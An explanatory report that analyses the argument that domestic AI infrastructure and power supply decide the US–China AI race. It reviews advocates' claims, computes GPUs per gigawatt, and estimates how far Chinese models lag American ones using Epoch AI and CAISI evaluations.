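# The US–China AI race and the claim that domestic infrastructure decides it

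## What does the infrastructure argument claim?

The infrastructure argument is that whichever country builds AI data centres and their power supply fastest will lead in artificial intelligence. Its American advocates usually conclude that the United States should build faster and keep its most advanced chips out of China. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* gives the plainest version, that the race "will be won by whoever scales investment and delivers infrastructure the fastest", provided the infrastructure is also reliable and benefits the wider economy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the paper in early 2025, based on research that OpenAI helped fund.

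The idea has support in both parties. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) recommended quicker grid connections to strengthen the American lead. E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* reports that six months later President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres and their power plants, and promised that the country would add as much electricity capacity that year as China.

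### Models, chips and power

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, computers pass enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust the parameters to find good values. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both require computing power, or compute, and frontier models (the most capable at a given date) require a great deal of it. The research institute Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to train Grok 4, a model Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year.

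Developers do that work by connecting many thousands of AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic that models need. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units, or GPUs. NVIDIA sells them in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall that hold 72 GPUs each. A rack from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation uses more than 100 kilowatts, as much power as 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of such racks, along with cooling equipment and backup generators.

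Companies state the size of these sites in units of power. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) shows only one operating site with more than a gigawatt for its computing equipment in November 2026, the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic. That equipment's capacity was estimated at about 1,037 megawatts, but such estimates can easily be off by a third. A gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion to install, including land and buildings, according to the cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

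A developer with the money and the chips still needs permission. Interconnection covers the approval and the new lines and substations that a power plant or large electricity user needs to join the grid. Permitting covers the other approvals. Local authorities typically require building, water and air permits, with air permits needed because diesel backup generators pollute. The National Environmental Policy Act can add an environmental review if a federal agency is involved.

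Export controls require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad, so Washington can stop an American company from selling its best AI chips to a Chinese buyer by refusing the licence.

### The five steps

With these terms the argument comes apart into five claims, each of which supports a policy of its own.

1. A lead in AI capability matters greatly for national power. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls building AI in the United States a national security and economic imperative. Taken alone, this step supports anything that might lengthen the lead, including research grants and visas for scientists. Power plants have not yet entered into it.

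2. More compute produces more capable models. Public data and its own research, Anthropic says, show capabilities growing predictably with the compute and energy that go into training. That gives a government reason to help companies buy chips. In OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), the company behind ChatGPT asks for federal loan guarantees so that AI developers can commit to American-made chips in bulk.

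3. The United States is short of electricity and permits, while China is not. American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid, according to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. The comparison in Anthropic's *Build AI in America* is between the more than 400 gigawatts that China added in a year and the several dozen that the United States added. This step supports public backing for new power supply: CSIS wants the Department of Energy to support at least 10 gigawatts of nuclear projects by 2030.

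4. Faster permitting and public support would remove that shortage. Here belong the "categorical exclusions" in the action plan, which the American Public Power Association lists among its proposals for data centres and which spare whole classes of project a detailed environmental review. OpenAI adds quicker interconnection for data centres that agree to cut their consumption when the grid is under strain. It also wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, under which certain orders go to the front of a manufacturer's queue.

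5. Denying China advanced chips preserves the lead. In a paper on the state of the competition in 2028, Anthropic asks for tighter controls on the compute that reaches Chinese laboratories. CSIS asks for more staff and better data at the Commerce Department to enforce the controls that exist.

People can accept some of these claims and reject others, and advocates do not always make all five. OpenAI's blueprint includes the first four but no request for chip controls on China.

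The fourth step is probably the easiest to separate from the rest, because America might be badly short of power for reasons that permit offices don't control. Anthropic lists supply chains, finance and labour as bottlenecks alongside regulation, and OpenAI reports waits of several years for large power transformers. Faster permits would not shorten that wait. Priority under the Defense Production Act would shorten it for data centres, but other customers would wait longer until factories made more transformers.

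The second step also doesn't produce a lead by itself. More compute could improve models in both countries without changing the gap between them, or a follower could copy at low cost what the leader spent heavily to discover. The third and fifth steps are in tension. China's plentiful electricity threatens an American lead in AI only if Chinese companies have chips to run on it, so the comparison of power plants matters much less if export controls work well. An advocate who argues strongly for both steps should explain how many chips they expect China to have.

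### How many chips does a gigawatt power?

The argument is made sometimes in gigawatts and sometimes in compute, and the power used per GPU is needed to convert between them. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, on sale in late 2026, is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA rates the rack at 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting, including the GPUs, the CPUs and the links inside the rack, which is about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU. The GPU itself accounts for about 2.3 kilowatts of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

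Two overheads come on top. The network between racks, with the machines that manage it, adds about 14%; Epoch AI takes that figure from a reference design for the previous generation of chips, so its use here is an approximation. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add more. Engineers express them as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment, and NVIDIA gives 1.1 for Vera Rubin systems. For a site with one gigawatt in total:

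1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.1 ÷ 1.14 ÷ 227 kW ≈ 3,500 racks, or about 253,000 GPUs.

The answer shifts a good deal with the assumptions.

| What the gigawatt has to cover | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|
| Bare GPUs at 2.3 kW, with no overheads | 435,000 |
| NVIDIA's inference scenario, with power-sharing software | 400,000 |
| Racks at full rating, plus networking and a PUE of 1.1 | 253,000 |
| The same racks and networking with a PUE of 1.4 | 199,000 |

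The 400,000 figure comes from NVIDIA, which says a site can hold up to 40% more racks if software moves unused power between them, because racks seldom all peak at once. NVIDIA was still running tests on Vera Rubin when it published the figure, and it acknowledges that training leaves less unused power than inference does. The PUE of 1.4 is Epoch AI's default for sites outside the largest cloud companies.

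In September 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, equated ten gigawatts with 4 to 5 million GPUs, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Taps Nvidia in $100B Compute Pact*. Five million GPUs would have 2 kilowatts each for the chip and everything that supports it, which is less than a Rubin chip reportedly draws alone. A gigawatt in an announcement is therefore better read as 200,000 to 400,000 current chips, and nearer 250,000 if they are to train models at full power. Some announcements count only the computing equipment's power, while others count the whole site's.

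Even a reliable chip count would not show how much computing a site can do. NVIDIA projects that training one very large model in a month will take a quarter as many GPUs with Rubin systems as with the previous generation. A country with older or weaker chips therefore needs more electricity for the same work, so comparing gigawatts alone will overstate its computing capacity.

### Why "domestic" is a separate claim from "more"

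The infrastructure argument concerns the location of compute as well as its quantity, and the claim that compute must be in the United States needs its own defence. Suppose an American cloud company owns chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Japanese developer. The developer gets the trained model, and the cloud company collects the rent and is subject to US law. Malaysia can tax the building or cut off its electricity. National totals of compute would count those chips as Malaysian, though the model trained on them is Japanese.

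The case is hypothetical, but companies routinely rent computing power remotely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many of the systems in its database are available through cloud services. Epoch AI often cannot find out which company uses a given site, or how much of it, because the rental contracts are secret.

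Users hardly notice where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. The technical case for building at home rests more on electricity supply than on latency. American AI data centres may need up to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, which is about 5% of average American generation but half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Few allies could host the whole build-out, though they could host part of it.

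The remaining arguments concern control and jobs. A government can inspect and protect infrastructure on its own territory, and the construction wages stay there. These considerations are real, but they do not make a model more capable. Advocates also use "domestic" loosely. A data centre in Texas full of chips from Taiwan is domestic only in its location. OpenAI acknowledges that factories in East Asia make the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and it wants an alliance that would spread American-supplied AI infrastructure to friendly countries.

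### What would count as winning?

In July 2025, Trump said of the AI race, "America is going to win it." Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) found that, for people who promote the idea of a race, victory means research breakthroughs, control of technical standards, and being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most human mental work) or to superintelligence, which would far exceed AGI. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the contest into five races, the first of which is AGI. Four meanings of winning matter most for the infrastructure argument, because the importance of data centres differs in each.

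One way to win the race is to have the best model. This fits the infrastructure argument well because training concentrates electricity demand at a few huge sites. Anthropic projected that it would need a 2-gigawatt data centre to develop a single advanced model in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. But that lead may not last. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, usage figures from the coding tool Cursor showed the top model changing almost every month in 2025.

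Winning can also mean using AI most widely. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls the contest a "diffusion marathon", in which the country that spreads AI through its economy comes out ahead. Inference still needs data centres, but success also depends on price and on firms' willingness to change how they work, and a slightly weaker model at a tenth of the price may do better. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered, but Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency and adoption.

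Military advantage is a third meaning. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* uses this meaning when it predicts faster scouting and targeting. The link to data centres is less direct here, because an army gains nothing from a national lead in commercial models until it buys the models, tests them and trains people to use them.

The most demanding meaning of winning the race is being first to build AI systems that improve themselves. If AI can do the research that produces better AI, a small head start could widen until nobody else can close it. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world depends on who gets it first. On this view, a few months matter enormously, and so does every delay in building a substation.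 The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that such an advantage exists and sees no race with a clear end point. He still wants America to build more power, a stronger manufacturing base and companies that use the technology, but a slow year would matter much less on his view than in a race to superintelligence.

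## Who makes the argument, and in what words?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House published the main American statements of the infrastructure argument between November 2024 and October 2025. In 2026 politicians, lobbyists and columnists took it up, and so did a Chinese state newspaper, which said the argument favours China.

### From "infrastructure is destiny" to the electron gap

OpenAI (2024) published its first infrastructure blueprint on 13 November, about a week after the presidential election. Its slogan was "infrastructure is destiny", and much of its reasoning was about investment. OpenAI argued that an estimated $175 billion in global funds would flow to Chinese-backed projects if American-backed ones did not attract it. It also wrote that China was fixated on taking the lead in AI by 2030 and was "building faster". In support of "building faster", it gave figures for nuclear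 power but no comparable ones for data centres or chips. China had 23 nuclear plants under construction against a handful in the United States, and had built as much nuclear capacity in ten years as America had in forty.

It made five proposals. States would get incentives to issue permits quickly in special AI zones, and Congress would pass an electricity transmission act as ambitious as the one that built the interstate highways. The government would commit to buying energy, which would lower the risk for private lenders. Civilian reactor builders would draw on the Navy's experience with small reactors. The countries of the Western Hemisphere would form a bloc large enough to compete with China's AI alliances. Only the argument for the bloc depends on competition with China. The case for transmission lines is domestic, since by some estimates 700 gigawatts of American solar projects and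 more than 200 gigawatts of wind were waiting for grid connections.

In July 2025 Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. It reached that figure in two ways. First, RAND had projected 117 gigawatts of AI demand worldwide, and the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data-centre power use, which gives a little over 50. Second, a handful of American companies would each want a 5-gigawatt site to train their best model, or 20 to 25 gigawatts together, and running models for users would take at least as much again. Both calculations estimate what the United States would need to keep its present share of a fast-growing industry, and neither uses China's electricity figures.

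Anthropic's report contrasts China, where construction permits typically take three to six months, with the United States, where environmental reviews and zoning decisions can take years. The comparison probably makes China look somewhat faster than it is. The Chinese figure comes from a law firm's checklist, in which the firm warns that complex projects in major cities may take longer. A gigawatt data centre is certainly a complex project. Anthropic also says that many Chinese officials skirt environmental reviews and that the United States should not adopt China's approach.

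Anthropic's main proposal was to lease Defense and Energy department land for data centres. Developers there would avoid state and local zoning and instead face a federal review, which Washington can speed up. Construction could take up to two years, so a site meant to open in 2028 needed its approvals by 2026. These measures would make sense even if China were building nothing, but the case for one other proposal depends on competition with China. It would let the president, as a last resort, use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect a frontier training site. Anthropic justifies this by the military advantage that democracies would otherwise lose.

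The White House released its AI Action Plan the same month. White House science office director Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote it, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The White House described "a race to achieve global dominance" and organised its response into three pillars covering innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The infrastructure pillar compares the two countries' power supply in one sentence, with no figures. Its requests are much more detailed. According to the full text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, they include federal land for data centres, a possible nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act, lighter rules under the main environmental laws, and keeping existing power plants open longer.

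Two other passages of the plan fit the infrastructure argument badly. In the third pillar, the White House calls America the current global leader in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models, so the worry must be about the future, or about power specifically. In the first pillar, it says the bottleneck to AI's full potential is slow adoption by large organisations, and "not necessarily the availability of models, tools, or applications". If that is right, slow adoption is a bigger problem than delays in building infrastructure.

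In *Electrons Are Destiny*, published in September 2025, OpenAI named the difference between how much generating capacity China and the United States were building the "electron gap". It estimated that China added 429 gigawatts in 2024, more than eight a week and about a third of total US capacity. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at over 400. China also had 33 reactors under construction, while the United States had none. OpenAI explained the gap politically, arguing that China can build quickly because party leaders order banks to lend and factories to go up, but that what it builds serves control and surveillance. It concluded that democracies have to show they can build as fast without giving up accountability.

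That makes the outcome a matter of values as well as capability, and it doesn't determine where the data centres should be built. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), written for Europe three months earlier, gives the same warning about China's 2030 goal and so calls for Americans and Europeans to work together.

### The letter of 27 October 2025

Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gives the fullest list of requests in a letter to Kratsios. Lehane (2025) compares the 429 gigawatts of capacity that China added in 2024 with the 51 that the United States added. He asks the government to close the electron gap by setting a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. OpenAI's public summary, *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), puts the argument in a catchier form, "Electrons are the new oil".

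The two capacity figures count nameplate capacity, the most that plants can produce, and solar and wind farms produce much less than that over a year. Lehane also writes that China's addition was more than half of global electricity growth and that the United States contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". The 12% works only as a comparison with China's addition, and OpenAI's summary does describe the US figure as roughly one-eighth of China's increase. It can't be a share of the world total, as the wording suggests, because 51 is 12% of 425, and China alone added more than that.

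Adding 100 gigawatts a year would nearly double what America added in 2024, but it wouldn't close the gap with China. If China kept adding 429 gigawatts a year, the gap would shrink from 378 gigawatts to 329. Lehane also justifies the target by saying that 100 gigawatts would meet ordinary demand and replace retired plants, with enough left to power AI. That is a reasonable way to set a target, but he doesn't show the calculation. Anthropic's estimate for the whole American AI sector was 50 gigawatts in total by 2028, half of what Lehane wants the country to add every year.

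Lehane's letter and *Electrons Are Destiny* also leave out a step between electricity and AI. The 429 gigawatts serve China's entire economy, and neither document gives a figure for the power that reaches data centres or for the number of AI chips China has to run on it.

Most of the letter is about what the government should do. Lehane wants to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which already supports chip factories, to the factories' suppliers, to makers of transformers and their special steel, and to AI servers and data centres. The materials reserve would work like the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, but would hold copper, aluminium, rare earths and raw chip materials instead of oil. On permits, he asks for firm deadlines in the process of connecting power plants to the grid and for faster reviews under the environmental laws. The last column of the table is a judgement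 about whether each request would still make sense if China were not a factor.

| Request | Lehane's reason | Does it depend on China? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GW of new capacity a year | The electron gap, rising demand and plant retirements | Partly. Demand and retirements would justify some target, perhaps a lower one |
| Tax credits for makers of transformers and special steel | Waits of over two years for critical equipment | No |
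| Tax credits for AI servers and data centres | Cheaper capital and faster building | Largely. Companies already plan to build, so a subsidy needs a national reason to build more |
| Grants and loans for producers of metals and chip materials | Chinese distortion of those markets | Largely |
| A reserve of metals and chip materials | Price swings, shortages and reliance on China | Largely |
| Faster environmental reviews and grid connections | Years of delay; one Midwestern power line took 13 | No |
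| Federal money for training | Too few electricians, mechanics and other skilled workers | No |

The metals requests depend on China because it dominates the supply of some materials, which would be true even if it had added no power plants in 2024. The headline comparison of 429 and 51 gigawatts directly supports only the first row, and only in part.

Lehane could fairly answer that the comparison with China makes reform more urgent. Congress never gets to many sensible reforms, and a permit reform that would be sensible in any decade becomes pressing if a rival is pulling ahead. The comparison can also affect how far reform should go. Quicker paperwork carries little risk, but shorter environmental reviews may miss real harms, and a government might accept more of that risk the more the race matters.

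The letter ends with two proposals that may be good ideas, but a shortage of power plants isn't a reason for either. Lehane suggests that AI companies which cooperate with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, should get protection from state laws on the safety and security of frontier models. He also proposes a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centres for government work that private investors would help fund.

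### Congress, the states and the press in 2026

By 2026 advocates were making the argument to a less friendly public. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted 473 data-centre bills from the 2026 legislative sessions. About 11% dealt with creating or increasing incentives, compared with over 32% of the 308 bills in Bernard's earlier set. On 14 July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) describes it as a pause of up to a year on permits for sites that draw 50 megawatts or more.

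In Washington, talk of the race now often comes with a promise about electricity bills. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (March 2026) says continued American leadership depends on data centres "built here at home", and calls on AI companies to provide or pay for all the energy they need. OpenAI signed it less than six months after Lehane asked for tax credits for data centres. In the House, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said America must build the energy infrastructure to "outcompete adversaries like Communist China", but that families shouldn't subsidise it. He was supporting a bill that would make state utility regulators consider charging data centres for the power and grid works they require. The bill passed in committee 52–0, the Missoula Current reported. The premise about China is the same as Lehane's, but here it comes with a demand that the companies pay.

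The state campaign had a different emphasis. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is a nonprofit that drafts model laws for state legislators. In March it was already promoting a "Right to Compute Act", which would bar states from restricting computing without a compelling interest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). In late July, about ten days after New York's moratorium, ALEC published a draft policy statement on data centres.

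ALEC's *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord* rejects bans and moratoria outright. Under its "permit by rule", a project would be approved automatically once the developer certified that it met fixed standards. Under a "shot clock", a completed application would count as approved if officials missed their deadline. Projects would remain subject to the rules in force when developers filed their plans, and states would compensate owners when new regulation significantly reduced the value of their property. In return, data centres would pay the costs they impose on the grid.

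The draft never names China. It warns that "other nations" are competing to host data centres, but most of its reasoning is about property rights and free markets. Another ALEC article, *Data Centers, Energy Demand, and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, warns that investors may choose one American state over another. A few days later, the advocacy group Independent Women brought in the race with China, calling data centres "the existential fight" that would decide who wins. It pointed to a five-year Chinese computing programme worth roughly $295 billion, which Beijing had reportedly brought forward to finish in 2028, but conceded that limited chip supply was a real hurdle for the programme. ALEC's proposals did not rely on the race, so a legislator could support or reject them for the same reasons as before.

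Some of the press versions are blunter than anything the companies wrote. In the Washington Examiner's *America has the chips. Here's what it's missing in race with China* (2026), Diana Furchtgott-Roth predicts that the country that adds reliable electricity fastest "will train the most powerful models". She says that China "has no permitting or environmental constraints", but by Anthropic's account Chinese projects need many permits and get them quickly. Her better evidence is that China connected more nuclear capacity in 2025 than the United States had in three decades. The claim also appears in ordinary news reporting. PBS's *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes* lists losing the American edge to China among the risks of a construction slowdown, without attributing the idea to anyone.

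### The same claim in Chinese state media

A Chinese reader can accept nearly every premise of *Electrons Are Destiny* and find it encouraging. Li (2026) does so in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article for the Global Times, a state newspaper. Li argues that whoever secures plentiful, cheap and reliable power gets an important ticket to the finals of the AI race. The article compares each country to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Li identifies America's short stave as electricity, which keeps the country from making full use of its better chips and models.

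Much of the evidence is American or Western. Li cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that US grid operators are likely to serve only about 28% of the more than 1,000 gigawatts that data centres have requested. The article also lists China's 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry power from the windy and sunny west and north to the cities, and its more than 380 gigawatts of capacity to move electricity between regions. OpenAI thinks new policy can close the gap, but Li treats it as structural, arguing that American companies build private power plants beside their data centres because the country's fragmented grid can't deliver what a national one can.

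But the barrel comparison also applies to China. Li grants that the United States is ahead in high-end chips. If advanced chips are China's shortest stave, more electricity, however cheap, won't raise the water level.

### What the speakers stand to gain

OpenAI has the most obvious interest in the argument. When Lehane wrote, its Stargate programme had nearly 7 gigawatts of data centres planned and needed over $400 billion of investment in three years. Tax credits for servers and data centres would directly reduce that cost. Anthropic expected to need very large training sites, and quicker approvals would help it get them.

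The race gives the Trump administration another reason for things it already wanted, such as fewer environmental rules and more fossil fuel. Energy companies gain customers. Chevron says it "stands ready to help power this future" in a reaction to the Action Plan collected by the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents. Evans can offer voters both a win over China and protection from higher bills. Developers would benefit from automatic permits, and ALEC (2026) says that business leaders meet legislators at its annual meeting. Furchtgott-Roth is a fellow at the Energy Policy Research Foundation, so her column putting energy at the centre of the race also promotes her own field. The Global Times can present Chinese state planning as a success.

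These interests don't make the argument false. A company that needs 5 gigawatts will notice a power shortage before most people do, and it has every reason to report it. The 429-gigawatt figure rests on public data from the US Energy Information Administration. Almost everyone who speaks about data centres has an interest, including opponents. Bernard tracks data-centre bills for an environmental justice group, but his counts could still be right.

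Two of OpenAI's figures still deserve less trust than the capacity figures, because the company has an interest in the argument and outsiders can't easily check them. Lehane's claim that the first $1 trillion of AI investment could add more than 5% to GDP over three years comes from an internal OpenAI analysis. The estimate that OpenAI's plans will require a fifth of the existing skilled-trades workforce comes from a study the company commissioned.

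The number of people and organizations making the argument isn't strong evidence for it, because they are not independent of one another. OpenAI helped fund the CSIS research and sent recommendations to the White House science office four months before the Action Plan came out. Lehane then cited the plan's support for the idea in his letter to one of the plan's writers. Even the agreement between OpenAI and the Global Times is weaker evidence than it seems, since both gain if readers believe that electricity decides the race.

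OpenAI's choice of remedies probably needs the most scrutiny. The company could be right that America is short of power and still favour solutions that suit a business with data centres to build. More transformers would help every electricity user, while a tax credit for AI servers would mainly help the companies that buy them.

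## How far behind are China's best models?

At the end of 2026, China's best AI models were probably six to seven months behind the best American ones on general tests. Other estimates from the same year range from three to nine months. Some publishers give a percentage instead, which can make the same gap look tiny.

The infrastructure argument is partly about keeping a lead, so it depends on how large that lead is. David Sacks, who helped write the White House's action plan, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A slow year of building would hardly matter if the lead were five years, and export controls would have nothing to preserve if China had already caught up.

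### The lag on Epoch AI's index

The capability lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

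For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model then available and calculates how long ago the best American model had the same score on Epoch's index. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model that set a record on the index from 2023 to 2025 was American.

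That comparison stops in December 2025, but the scores Epoch AI collected up to 1 September 2026 are enough to continue it. For some of the Chinese models that set a national record, the table lists the latest American record-holder each one equalled, within the same one-point tolerance.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | American model it equalled | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 4.3 months |
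| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 3.8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 (April 2025) | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro (June 2025) | 7.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 6.4 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 5.3 months |

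Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba makes the Qwen models. On these figures, the lag roughly doubled between mid-2025 and January 2026, then shrank about two months by July.

The index is less precise than the decimals suggest. If Kimi K3 had scored a fifth of a point higher, it would have matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in March, and its lag would have been 4.4 months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passed those scores about seven and three months before K3's release, so K3 could plausibly have been three to seven months behind.

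The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a Chinese company sets a new record. K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model on 1 September, so by then the lag had grown from 5.3 months to 6.8 without any setback in China. Two accurate estimates made six weeks apart could therefore differ by a month and a half.

In July 2026 K3 also outscored every Google, Meta and xAI model on the index, though some of those margins were within the uncertainty. The American lead that summer came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

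### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5.

CAISI borrows its scoring method from exam marking. Item response theory treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the record of who got what right. In the version that CAISI uses, the probability p that a model solves a task depends only on the model's capability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

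p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty, δ, equals the model's capability, θ. Its odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap in capability. CAISI reports capability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day before V4 Pro, scored 1260, and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 roughly 12 times V4 Pro's odds on any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it nearly 60% of the time. But if V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 99% of the time, so an easy test will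 show almost no difference between them.

The individual results show this clearly.

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | Shown only to a few outsiders | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
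| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Three school mathematics competitions | Yes | 96–100% | 96–97% |

In school mathematics the two models are nearly level. In hacking, GPT-5.5 solves more than twice as many tasks.

The table is also a reason to treat "12 times the odds" with some caution. Apart from one maths test that GPT-5.5 answered perfectly, the largest ratio on any benchmark is about five, for hacking. This is partly because each benchmark includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither does, which dilute the ratio. But the method also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which looks doubtful for a model that is level in maths and far behind in hacking.

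The overall result also depends on the weighting, because CAISI counts each of five domains equally. In the V4 results, cyber and abstract reasoning contain one benchmark each, so two of V4 Pro's three worst results carry two-fifths of the weight. CAISI also estimated the cyber result from a sample of the tasks.

Epoch AI's index nevertheless gives almost the same estimate for this model. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on it, within a point of GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old at the time. That is good evidence that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, but it isn't good evidence that China was, because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier and that model scores almost two points higher on the index. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which is a more limited claim than calling it the best in China.

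A model that lags can still be good value. CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks. But no Chinese model was both very cheap and close to the frontier. Kimi K3 is stronger than V4 Pro, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, put its cost at $0.94 per task in July, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for V4 Pro.

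### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Six weeks after the V4 report, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber capability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months in April to six in June, but it used a different set of tests each time. The GLM-5.2 results leave out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had one of its worst scores, and add a second cyber test, ExploitBench. On PortBench, the private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below V4 Pro's 44%. Some of the two-month drop is probably real progress, since Epoch AI also places GLM-5.2 above V4 Pro, but we can't tell how much from CAISI's two reports.

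Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint work by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking ability, and the way K3 was hosted limited the number of tests.

ExploitBench scores how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target's machine, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report had put GPT-5.5, a model from April, at 41%, so K3 was at least three months behind on this test.

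The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models completed it in six or seven. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success doesn't mean that K3 could break into a well-run company.

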